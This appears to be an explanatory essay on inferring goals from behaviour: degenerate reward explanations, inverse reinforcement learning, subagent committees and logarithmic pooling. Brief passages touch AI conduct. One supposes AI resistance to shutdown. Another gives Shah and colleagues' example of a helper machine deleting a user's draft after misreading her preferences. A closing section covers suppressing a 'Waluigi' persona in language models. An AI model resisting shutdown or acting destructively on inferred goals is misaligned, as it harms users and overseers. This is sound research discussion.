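Suppose a helper can decide the result of a chess game for a player but doesn't know whether she wants to win or lose. The result she wants is worth 1 to her and the other is worth −1. If he makes her win and she wanted to lose, she ends up 2 points below the best result, which is the largest possible shortfall. If he tosses a coin, she is 1 point short on average whichever result she wanted, and no other method guarantees a smaller shortfall. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a general theorem of this kind, which Tom Everitt and others proved in 2017. It states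 that whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which he falls short by at least half of the worst possible amount.

### Bad at winning or good at losing?

A chess player loses nearly every game. She looks two moves ahead, takes any piece she can, and walks into traps that take longer to spring. She could be trying to win and planning badly, or trying to lose and planning well.

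More games would settle that question as it stands. When an opponent leaves his queen undefended, she takes it, which someone good at losing would not do. But no number of games can rule out that she wants to lose and makes mistakes that lead her to exactly these moves. The table lists five explanations that fit every move she makes.

| Explanation | What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|---|
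| Weak player | To win | Looks two moves ahead and picks the best-looking move |
| Mirror image | To lose | Looks two moves ahead and picks the worst-looking move |
| Obedient maximiser | To make exactly the moves she makes | Picks the move with the highest immediate reward |
| Obedient minimiser | To avoid exactly the moves she makes | Picks the move with the lowest immediate reward |
| Creature of habit | Nothing | Ignores rewards and follows a fixed rule |

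Mindermann and Armstrong call the obedient maximiser, the obedient minimiser and the creature of habit degenerate. The maximiser's reward is 1 for the move $\pi$ makes and 0 for every other, much like the rigged function $U_\pi$. The minimiser's reward is the negative of this.

The five explanations predict the same games but imply different ways to help her. A coach who believed the first would teach her about traps, while one who believed the second would teach her to stop taking queens. If she were an obedient maximiser, she would not need a coach, because her every move would already be perfect.

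### Why the wrong explanations are short

The argument about length has two steps. First, any explanation can generate the policy, by running its planner on its reward. That instruction has some fixed length $a$, so the policy can't be much harder to describe than the explanation:

$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + a$$

Second, a short wrapper turns the policy into each of the degenerate explanations. For the creature of habit, the wrapper is "ignore the reward and do what $\pi$ does", with a reward of zero everywhere. For the obedient maximiser, it is "reward whatever $\pi$ would do, then take the action with the highest reward", which a programmer can write as a simple loop. The obedient minimiser needs the same wrapper with two signs changed. If the longest wrapper takes $b$ bits, then

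$$K(\text{degenerate}) \le K(\pi) + b \le K(p, R) + a + b$$

This holds for every explanation $(p, R)$, including the shortest. If $a + b$ is 70 bits and the shortest explanation of a person's policy takes a billion bits, each degenerate explanation is at most 70 bits longer. The result depends on the language, since a contrived one could encode the explanation we want as a single digit. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore restrict the result to languages in which these simple operations have short programs, as they do in ordinary programming languages.

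Flipping both signs is just as cheap. Let $-p$ be the planner that reverses the sign of any reward it receives and then does what $p$ would do. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

so the mirror image costs at most one extra instruction. For the chess player it may cost nothing. "Score a win 1 and a loss −1, then pick the highest" becomes "score a win −1 and a loss 1, then pick the lowest".

Penalising computing time, as Kosoy does, doesn't remove the degenerate explanations either. The creature of habit runs as fast as the policy itself. The obedient maximiser may have to run the policy once for each legal move, but with forty legal moves and a penalty equal to the logarithm of the running time, this adds only about 5 bits.

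### Is the right explanation any longer?

So far, nothing shows that a degenerate explanation is more probable than the right one. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, an explanation that is 70 bits shorter than another has a prior probability about $10^{21}$ times as high. If "a weak player who wants to win" were the shortest way to generate the player's moves, each degenerate explanation would contain it as a component and be slightly longer, and we would reject all three by Occam's razor.

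Mindermann and Armstrong therefore need a second premise, that the explanation people would endorse is longer than the degenerate ones. They present this as a conjecture and give three arguments for it:

- Human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An endorsed explanation has to include the size of every such bias.
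- People disagree about what is rational. They give different answers to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles that leads many people to violate independence, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one verdict takes information that isn't in the policy.
- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple method of separating preferences from rationality for a very long time without finding one.

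One critic accepted that the degenerate explanations are short but rejected this second premise. Human behaviour is complicated, so the endorsed explanation could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate it. The critic added that the same argument would count against using Occam's razor in physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and "an empty void, plus a law that the whole of history then happens" is a degenerate explanation of the same kind. Physicists haven't finished their search either, but few people conclude that the razor is useless to them.

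One of the paper's two authors replied that the endorsed explanation determines both the policy and how far the person falls short of her own goals in every situation. For an obedient maximiser, this shortfall is always zero. A compressed file that unpacks into two unrelated pictures must be larger than a file that unpacks into only one of them. So the endorsed explanation must be longer, unless there is a simple way to derive the biases from the policy, and nobody has found one.

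This reply is weaker than it looks. If the critic is right, there is a simple way, which is to find the shortest program that generates the policy, separate its planner from its reward, and compare its choices with the best ones. This method can be described in a few lines but would take impossibly long to run, so the failure to find it in practice is little evidence that it doesn't exist. The second premise remains unproven, though it may still be true, because the shortest program for a human may not contain a planner and a reward. The critic suspected this, and expected a mature science of the mind to describe many components, with people arguing over which of them counted as wants.

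The comparison with physics also fails, for two reasons. As another commenter pointed out, physicists can watch the same laws act on many different starting conditions, but an observer sees a person's planner act only on the reward she has. It also matters little which of two physical theories we choose if they agree about every possible experiment. For example, it is only a convention that electrons have negative charge, whereas a helper who gets the sign of a reward wrong will work against the person he means to help.

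The mirror image is therefore the strongest part of the result, because it doesn't need the second premise. Swapping "highest" for "lowest" and 1 for −1 makes the theory no more elaborate. This answers the critic's objection that one can make two cancelling changes to any theory, and that Occam's razor normally rejects the more elaborate version. Even when the flip adds a few bits, a different choice of language could reverse the difference.

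A single bit of outside information would determine the sign. The author who replied to the critic thought two bits would rule out all three degenerate explanations, but expected others to take their place. For example, the chess player could be treated as a creature of habit when playing white and an obedient maximiser when playing black.

### Assuming something about the planner

Most researchers respond by restricting the planner, which rejects the theorem's premise that any planner is possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers rewards from behaviour, they usually assume that people plan optimally or nearly so. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists who study sequences of choices rely on a similar assumption. Such assumptions can work well in practice. Rawat and Rust describe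 how researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh time, distance, hills and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

Fixing the planner rules out the degenerate explanations that use a different planner, but some ambiguity remains. A constant reward makes every policy optimal in every environment, so no observation can rule it out. Other rewards may fit an agent's behaviour in one environment but not in another, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) narrows these down by letting the observer choose several environments in which to watch an optimal agent. That wouldn't help when the planner is unknown, because Mindermann and Armstrong's argument applies to the agent's behaviour in all the environments together.

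Another ambiguity is called potential shaping. Take any function $\Phi$ of the situation, and let $s'$ be the situation that follows $s$ after action $a$. If later rewards count for $\gamma$ times as much per step, then the reward

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

leads to the same behaviour as $r$. In chess, with $\gamma = 1$, we could give the player 5 points whenever she gets ahead in material and take them back when she loses the lead or the game ends. The total for a complete game never changes, so neither do her best moves, and an observer can't tell whether she enjoys being ahead.

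*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that expert behaviour identifies a reward only up to a change of this kind, even when the observer knows the planner. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general sets of situations and actions, with the environment held fixed. The ambiguity is harmless in that environment, but if the environment's rules changed, two rewards that had always led to the same actions could lead to different ones.

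Researchers can use the same formula and still disagree about how the agent plans. Rawat and Rust point out that economists and machine-learning researchers often end up with the formula that MacDermott and colleagues used for imperfect choices, applied to each action's long-run value. In the economists' version, the person always takes the best action but has reasons the observer can't see. For example, a driver might take the slow road because she needs petrol. In the machine-learning version, the person favours randomness for its own sake. Others use the formula for someone who makes mistakes. The formula fits the driver's choices equally well whether she needed petrol or made a mistake, but a navigation app should correct her only if she made a mistake.

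Assuming the wrong planner can lead a machine to harm the person it is trying to help. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer who explains this by a bias towards short-term pleasure might conclude that she enjoys writing at night. A machine trying to help her might then delete her draft so that she could write it again.

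However, an agent with a known bias can reveal more about its preferences than a rational agent would. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whatever the rewards near it are worth, so her behaviour reveals nothing about them. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows she is optimistic learns which reward she prefers.

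Restricting the planner therefore makes it possible to infer preferences, but the restriction can't come from the behaviour alone. Mindermann and Armstrong, who reached the same conclusion, call such restrictions normative assumptions because they specify what counts as roughly rational. They infer that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about one another's mistakes. Knowing something about the reward may not be a substitute for restricting the planner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses what happens when the assumed model of behaviour is wrong, and finds that knowing something about the true reward changes the analysis little. Recent work on several interacting agents, such as *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), still assumes that some of the players are approximately optimal, and aims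 only to find a reward that would produce roughly the same strategic behaviour as the true one.

### Asking her, or looking inside

Another reply is that the observer has more than behaviour to go on, because the chess player can say that she wanted to win and overlooked the trap. But speaking is also behaviour, and a creature of habit could say the same words. To treat them as evidence of what she wants, we need another normative assumption, that she is sincere and knows what she wants. This assumption is reasonable for most chess players.

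Formal surveys have a similar problem. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) considers a person who is repeatedly asked which of two courses of events she prefers. Even with unlimited answers, whether an observer can recover a reward equivalent to hers depends on how people turn rewards into answers.

Looking inside the agent is more promising, because two programs with the same output can work differently. Suppose Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to please Bob and think, based on his confidence, that he will win. Her call fits both explanations, but the program that produced it would use different evidence in each case.

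To use this difference, an observer has to know which parts of the program represent the cards, Bob's mood and Alice's wishes. A reader asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it would help only if combined with a function that maps the brain's state to beliefs, preferences and biases. That seems right, though the model alone could still rule out some explanations. If nothing in Alice's brain responded to Bob's manner, for example, she couldn't be calling because of it.

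An agent's beliefs are also unknown. The losing chess player might plan well and want to win, but think she is playing a variant in which the first player to be checkmated wins. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much of an agent's world-model its behaviour leaves undetermined, and what the agent might therefore do in new situations. If a friend explained the rules to the chess player, she would change her play if she had misunderstood them, but not if she wanted to lose.

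### Predicting well with the wrong goal

Shah and colleagues tested whether a computer could learn an agent's planner and reward together. They simulated twelve agents moving through 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had positive or negative rewards. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or easily tempted, and half of the twelve also acted somewhat randomly. A neural network designed for planning learned to imitate each agent. The researchers then planned optimally for the inferred reward and measured what percentage of the maximum true reward this earned.

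Assuming that every agent was optimal earned 67.0 per cent on average, and assuming noisy rationality earned 79.7 per cent. When the network first learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, the average rose to 89.5 per cent. The known rewards provide examples of one planner acting on many different goals, which the physicist has and the ordinary observer lacks. The method still assumes that the agent plans the same way across similar tasks.

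The researchers also tried the harder case where no rewards were known. In some versions, they first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, so that it started out close to rational. The table gives the results for the perfect planner. The predictions are for new grids with the same rewards but different walls.

| How the network learned | Actions predicted | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|
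| Planner and reward in turn, rational start | 62.8% | 86.2% |
| Planner and reward in turn, no rational start | 63.0% | −4.2% |
| Both at once, rational start | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Both at once, no rational start | 72.4% | 2.6% |

When the network learned the planner and reward in turn, the rational start made almost no difference to its predictions, but without that start the inferred reward was worse than useless. The most accurate predictor also inferred a nearly worthless reward. The exact figure of 2.6 deserves some caution because Shah and colleagues report the same average for all twelve agents, but the pattern still fits Mindermann and Armstrong's argument.

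Learning the planner also had a practical drawback. When the agent planned perfectly, an exact planning procedure earned 98.1 per cent, about ten points more than the networks, but it earned only 8.7 per cent when the agent was noisily rational. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for now, the inaccuracy of planning with a network outweighs the benefit of learning people's biases.

Mindermann and Armstrong's result undermines the inference from "this description in terms of goals is short and accurate" to "these are the chess player's goals". It doesn't affect the compression view's claim about prediction, because all five explanations of the chess player predict her moves perfectly.

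The compression view does need to exclude explanations in which the reward has no effect on behaviour. Even Dennett's lectern has such an explanation, with an empty reward and a planner that always stays put. Orseau and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the planner and the list of goals in advance, and Kosoy avoids it by requiring that a policy be hard to match at achieving its goal. Kosoy's requirement is also an assumption about planning. It would give the chess player a low score both for wanting to win and for wanting to lose, however much she cared about the result, because very simple programs can lose as often as she does.

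## Treating several agents as one

All five explanations of the losing chess player treat her as a single agent or as none. But perhaps she wants both to win and to catch the last train, and plays carelessly after ten o'clock. Two agents who take turns might then describe her better than one. Several agents can also be treated as one. When a funeral procession reaches the junction, the driver predicts the movement of the whole procession instead of predicting each of its twenty cars separately.

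The compression view suggests counting agents in whichever way makes the whole description shortest, for both groups and individuals. A group is worth treating as one agent if an observer can predict a lot about what some members will do from what the others do. If no single preference ranking fits a person's choices but a few rankings together do, she is worth treating as several agents.

### Merging units that act together

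Memarian, Touzel and colleagues (2022), in *Summarizing Societies*, looked for a way to replace many simple agents with a few higher-level ones. This reduces the number of agents, whereas merging equivalent models reduces the number of models an observer needs of one agent.

In reinforcement learning, a learner can treat two states as one if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to states that it can also treat as one. A bisimulation metric turns this yes-or-no test into a distance, so the learner can also merge states that are nearly equivalent. Memarian and colleagues applied this idea to joint actions, which are lists of what every other agent does on one turn. The version they analysed, which they call crude, distinguishes joint actions according to what the learner has experienced.

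Treating several agents as one can reduce the number of actions a learner has to consider. For example, ten army units with five possible orders each have $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, possible joint actions. If one commander controls all ten units and only ever uses 20 plans, the learner can model the commander as a single agent with 20 possible actions.

Having fewer joint actions matters for regret, the reward a learner misses by not following the best policy from the start. In many simple learning problems, worst-case regret grows with the square root of the number of options to tell apart. If that held here, going from 9.8 million joint actions to 20 would divide it by about 700. Memarian and colleagues showed that their abstraction improves minimax regret, the lowest worst-case regret that any method can guarantee, by an easily interpreted factor. They used it to measure how much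 a learner gains by merging a particular group of agents.

They tried the measure on a large collection of Diplomacy games between people. In this board game, seven players compete for a majority of 34 supply centres, and they all give orders to their units at the same time (*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, 2022). *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) puts the number of legal joint actions per turn at between $10^{21}$ and $10^{64}$, so a learner badly needs a summary.

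The compression factor correlated strongly with how far the low-level units actually belonged to the same player. According to a longer abstract of the paper, credited to Riemer, Touzel and colleagues, the measure also revealed key moments when players exerted stronger control over their units.

This test concerned who commands which units, not which players were allied. Units are an easy case because they have no wishes of their own. Allied players coordinate some moves and keep others to themselves, and either can break the alliance when that benefits them. Two players who both fear a third may also make matching moves without any agreement, like two shopkeepers who both bring in their tables when it rains. Coordinated behaviour alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart, just as the joint measure of optimisation wasn't enough to tell whether Ann or Bob had pulled the lever.

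Any such count must also allow for short records. After 40 turns, ten units have used at most 40 of their 9.8 million joint actions, whether they have one commander or ten. With two units and four orders each, 40 turns are more informative, because independent units choosing evenly would use about 15 of the 16 combinations. If the two units have used only four combinations, they probably have something in common.

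An observer who merges several agents into one also needs to know how much information is lost. *Building Optimal Macroscopic Representations of Complex Multi-agent Systems* uses information theory to measure this loss, and applies the measures to a model of international relations. Merging two countries loses almost no information if they always act alike, but if they are rivals, the merged description no longer shows the rivalry.

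### A committee with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth argued that a single chooser can be better described as several. His example is someone who prefers any topping to plain cheese pizza and likes pepperoni and mushroom together best. She won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. No dealer can trade her back to where she started, as he could the stamp collector, because her preferences contain no cycle.

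With only four pizzas, one could give pepperoni and mushroom the same utility and explain her refusals to swap as inertia. A fifth pizza, a large pepperoni, rules this out. She prefers it to the ordinary pepperoni but still won't give up her mushroom pizza for it. If refusing to swap in either direction meant equal utility, mushroom would have the same utility as both sizes of pepperoni. But the large one must have a higher utility than the ordinary one, so no utility function over pizzas fits her preferences.

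A committee of two does fit. One member cares only about the amount of pepperoni, the other only about the amount of mushroom, and each can veto any swap that would leave that member worse off. If we write each pizza as a pair of utilities, with the pepperoni member's first, plain is (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1), both toppings (1, 1) and large pepperoni (2, 0). She accepts a swap if neither number falls and at least one rises.

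Wentworth pointed out that a committee of this kind can represent any acyclic preferences over a finite set of options. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension. For someone who always wants more toppings but won't give up one to get another, it equals the number of toppings. Ten toppings give 1,024 possible pizzas and 523,776 pairs to compare, but ten members, each described in a few words, can represent all of this person's preferences.

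Other preferences need many more members. A classic theorem puts the maximum at half the number of options when there are at least four. With 1,000 options, describing a committee of 500 arbitrary rankings would take about 4.3 million bits, while a table that records "better", "worse" or "neither" for every pair takes only about 0.8 million. Such a committee always exists, but it is a good description only when it has few members and their preferences are simple.

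Wentworth also used committees to explain agents whose preferences depend on how they got where they are. Someone might prefer New York to Boston if she has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has just come from Philadelphia. We can remove the apparent inconsistency by splitting New York into two states, "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia". She can't move directly from one to the other, so she has no preference between them, and her preferences are again incomplete.

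In a market, this hidden state is who owns what. Suppose Alice will sell a mushroom for two peppers, Bob wants four, and a buyer offers three. The market accepts if Alice owns all the mushrooms and refuses if Bob does, even though it holds the same number in both cases. Wentworth concluded that a market can be impossible to exploit and still have no utility function. He suggested that people are similar, and that they behave roughly as a committee would.

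One reader asked what the pizza eater would do if she had neither topping and had to pick one. Wentworth replied that her preferences don't determine this, because the choice depends on how the system works inside. Modelling her as a committee therefore predicts which swaps she accepts but not every choice she makes.

A commenter on *Why Subagents?* doubted that minds require unanimity among their parts, since people who struggle with themselves seem to have factions competing for control. Another replied that an observer can ignore any part too weak to block the decision, and the rest will look like a committee whose members each have a veto. This makes the theory fit more cases but also harder to refute, because the observer decides which parts count after seeing what the person did.

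### How many rankings explain a set of choices

Using several rankings to explain a person's choices from menus allows just as much freedom, because $N$ rankings, each with a different item at the top, can fit any choices among $N$ alternatives. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler proved that $N-1$ rankings are always enough.

To see why, pick an alternative $z$ that she does not choose from the full menu. Give each of the other $N-1$ alternatives a ranking in which it comes first and $z$ comes second. If she chooses one of those alternatives from some menu, the ranking that puts it first explains the choice. If she chooses $z$, the menu isn't the full one, so some other alternative $x$ is missing from it. The ranking with $x$ first and $z$ second explains this choice, because $z$ is the highest-ranked alternative available.

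They also proved that, as $N$ grows, the share of choice functions that fewer than $N-1$ rankings can explain falls towards zero.

With ten alternatives, nine subagents, each with its own ranking, can therefore explain any choices a person makes. Writing down the nine rankings takes only about 196 bits, but we must also record which one she used for each of the 1,013 menus. If the subagents take turns in no particular pattern, this takes about 3.2 bits per menu, or over 3,200 bits in total, so the explanation is longer than a plain list of her choices, which takes about 2,290 bits.

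Systematic choices can need fewer rankings, and even then subagents may not be needed to explain them. Suppose a diner always orders the second most expensive dish. With four dishes, numbered from cheapest to most expensive, two rankings explain all her choices: 2, 1, 4, 3 and 3, 1, 4, 2. From the full menu she picks dish 3, the top of the second ranking. If dish 3 is sold out, she picks dish 2, the top of the first. In general, about $\log_2 N$ rankings are enough for a menu of $N$ dishes, so ten would cover 1,000 dishes. But the rule "take the second most expensive" is a shorter description than a set of rankings like these, and it needs only one ranking, by price.

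Subagents are therefore a good explanation only if an observer can also give a short rule for which of them decides when. "She plays to win until ten o'clock and then plays to finish" gives such a rule. Wentworth's committee has one too, since every member can veto every decision.

### Would the committee merge into one agent?

In 2023, Wentworth withdrew part of his argument after Nate Soares of MIRI convinced him that a committee whose members have vetoes passes up gains they could all share. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which Wentworth wrote with David Lorell, argues this using an example in which the two choose pizzas together. Lorell gives mushroom a utility of 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3. Wentworth gives anchovy 1, mushroom 2 and pepperoni 3.

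Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. They could sign a contract to give up these vetoes. They would then sometimes trade mushroom for anchovy and sometimes anchovy for pepperoni, and would end up with less mushroom and more pepperoni.

This may not suit both of them. Suppose that on a quarter of evenings they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on the rest they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If both waive their vetoes, David loses his favourite too often. They can fix this by randomising, so that John waives his veto for certain and David waives his with probability one third.

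| Arrangement | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Both waive them | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| John waives, David waives with probability 1/3 | 2.75 | 1.50 |

When the probability is one third, they still eat anchovy on three quarters of evenings. The only change is that they eat pepperoni instead of mushroom on the remaining quarter, which both prefer.

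*Why Not Subagents?* argues that the same method works whenever a system prefers option B to option A but won't trade either of them for a third option C, or C for either of them. If no three options fit this pattern, a utility function already describes the system's preferences, apart from some reluctance to swap between options of equal utility. Only a utility maximiser would then have preferences that nobody has a reason to change. If the argument is right, it also counts against Elliott Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down.

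However, the contract has to be binding, because someone always wants to leave after the draw. If David has to waive his veto, he averages 2.25 instead of the 2.50 he had before. If he keeps it, John averages 1 instead of 1.25. People can sign such contracts, but it is less clear what would enforce one between two parts of a mind or two organs in a body.

Another difficulty the post lists is that its committee members think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they vote on a swap. This is odd, although a designer or natural selection might take the place of that foresight. The post also notes that members who expect different offers may disagree about which contract is fair. Others have added that arranging contracts takes resources and that members may misreport what they want. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each keep their own valuation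 private, no voluntary arrangement without an outside subsidy can guarantee every trade that would benefit both.

Critics also denied that the committee needs to complete its preferences. They argued that it loses out because it judges each swap alone. If it looked ahead and knew that an offer of pepperoni would follow the anchovy, it could accept the anchovy as a step from mushroom to pepperoni and still have no general preference between anchovy and pepperoni. Wentworth suspected that this reply works only in small examples. He expected that in a larger world with many possible trades, a system that avoids all such losses would behave like a single maximiser.

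The two positions are closer than they look. In the example above, the randomised contract maximises twice David's utility plus John's. That sum is 7 for pepperoni, 7 for anchovy and 4 for mushroom, so an observer could describe the pair as one agent who is indifferent between pepperoni and anchovy. But if the proportions of the two kinds of evening were reversed, John would be the one to randomise, and the contract would maximise David's utility plus twice John's. Which single agent the members become therefore depends on both their preferences and the offers they expected when they signed, so the critics are right that the completed preferences did not exist from the start.

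### Adding up the members' utilities

It is no accident that the contract maximises a weighted sum. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a rational group can hardly do anything else. Suppose that David, John and the group they form all have preferences between gambles that meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever both members are. The group's expected utility can then depend only on David's expected utility and John's. A coin toss between two gambles averages all three of these numbers, so the relationship has to be linear:

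$$U_{\text{group}} = w_D\,U_D + w_J\,U_J$$

apart from a constant that makes no difference. If the group also prefers whatever both members prefer, it never needs a negative weight.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Utilities have no natural scale, so doubling all of David's utilities and halving his weight leaves the group's preferences unchanged. Knowing only what David and John each prefer therefore isn't enough to work out what the group should prefer. That also requires a way to compare their utilities, which might come from a bargain or a shared idea of fairness.

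Richard Ngo argued in 2025 that a weighted sum is too inflexible to describe coalitions. For example, suppose David and John have ten free hours to share. Each hour spent on David's garden is worth 2 to David, and each hour spent on John's boat is worth 1 to John. With equal weights, maximizing the sum puts all ten hours into the garden. If John's weight is more than twice David's, all ten go to the boat. At exactly twice, every division of the time is equally good. No weights make five hours each the single best choice, though many pairs of friends would agree on that split. With equal weights, John would also have a reason to claim that each hour on the boat was worth 3 to him, because he would then get all ten hours.

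A defender could answer that most activities become less rewarding the longer they last. If each member's utility is the logarithm of his hours, equal weights give five hours each. That solves the division of time but not the exaggeration, and it doesn't help if members join, leave or stop trusting one another. A real coalition would then renegotiate, but a group that maximises a fixed sum has no reason to, because any change of weights looks like a loss by the old weights. The same rigidity in the pizza contract is unwelcome to whoever loses the draw, but without it neither member would gain anything by signing.

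### When pooling benefits every member

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, kept the weighted sum but represented each member agent $i$ as a probability distribution $P_i$ over outcomes, which describes both what the agent expects and what it favours. The agent's utility for an outcome $o$ is $\ln P_i(o)$. They chose this measure because training a language model amounts to raising the log probability it gives to real text.

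If we add up the members' log probabilities with weights $\beta_i$ that sum to one, and convert the total back into probabilities, we get the logarithmic pool:

$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The alternative is the linear pool, $\sum_i \beta_i P_i(o)$, which amounts to drawing a member at random and letting it decide.

A member benefits if its average utility is higher when the pool picks the outcome than when the member does. Lee and colleagues show that the gain is

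$$\Delta_i = H(P_i) - H(P) - D(P \,\|\, P_i)$$

where $H$ is entropy, or unpredictability, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. So a member gains only if the pool is more predictable than the member is, by more than the divergence between them.

Suppose Ann and Bob are deciding how to spend an evening. Both strongly favour the cinema. Ann's second choice is a concert and Bob's is a football match, and Bob's probabilities are the same as Ann's with the concert and the match swapped. With equal weights, Ann's scores, which are the same as Bob's, are as follows.

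| Who picks | Cinema | Concert | Football | Ann's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann alone | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.36 |
| Linear pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.45 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.32 |

Both gain from the logarithmic pool because it multiplies probabilities, so an outcome that either of them dislikes becomes unlikely. This works like a soft version of the veto and moves probability towards the cinema, which they both favour. Both lose from the linear pool, which gives Ann football one time in twenty.

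Lee and colleagues proved that the linear pool can never make some members better off without making others worse off. This follows from the formula for $\Delta_i$. A mixture of distributions is at least as unpredictable as its members are on average, so the weighted average of the members' gains can't be positive.

They also proved that if there are only two outcomes, two agents with different beliefs can't both benefit, even from a logarithmic pool. Suppose the only options are the cinema and the concert, and Ann gives the cinema a probability of 0.9 while Bob gives it 0.6. Both favour the cinema, so each gains only if the pool gives the cinema a higher probability than they do. But the pool's probability, 0.79, lies between theirs, so Bob gains 0.08 and Ann loses 0.25. With three or more outcomes, the logarithmic pool can benefit everyone, as in the table, but for some sets of agents no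 weights would make them all better off.

These gains are measured against an unusual baseline, in which an agent on its own acts by sampling from its own distribution. If Ann instead went to the cinema every evening, her average utility would be $\ln 0.9$, or −0.11, far better than she does in the pool. Much of her gain from joining Bob comes from the pair's choices varying less than hers do, and a utility maximiser wouldn't need a partner for that. It isn't obvious that results about agents that act as they predict carry over to agents that choose the best option.

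A group's members can themselves be groups, and what benefits Ann may not benefit every part of her. Suppose she is the equal-weight pool of two subagents. The first gives the cinema 0.71 and the concert 0.28, and the second gives them 0.97 and 0.02. When Ann joins Bob in the logarithmic pool, her average utility rises by 0.04. The first subagent gains 0.13, but the second, which cares almost only about the cinema, loses 0.12 because the pool is less predictable than that subagent. Lee and colleagues proved that such cases exist, so an observer can't infer that a coalition benefits its members' subagents just because it benefits the members.

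They also proved that any distribution can be split into any number of different subagents whose pooled distribution is exactly the original, a counterpart of the result about $N-1$ rankings. Since everything can be written as a coalition, being able to write a system that way is no evidence that it is one. Requiring every subagent to benefit does restrict the possible coalitions, but it selects for ones that are stable in the model, not for short descriptions.

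Lee and colleagues apply the model to language models, whose last layer usually converts a list of scores into probabilities. If those scores are a sum of contributions, the network is a logarithmic pool. They consider giving more weight to a benevolent persona, nicknamed Luigi, while keeping the network's overall output almost unchanged. If no component that agrees with Luigi loses weight, some component that opposes it, a "Waluigi", must gain weight. This follows almost directly from arithmetic, since a sum can stay the same while one term grows only if something else offsets it. They also prove that, for a given limit on the total change, bringing out the Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than reinforcing Luigi alone, to a first approximation. They add that the components need not correspond to any persona or circuit that a researcher could find in a trained network.
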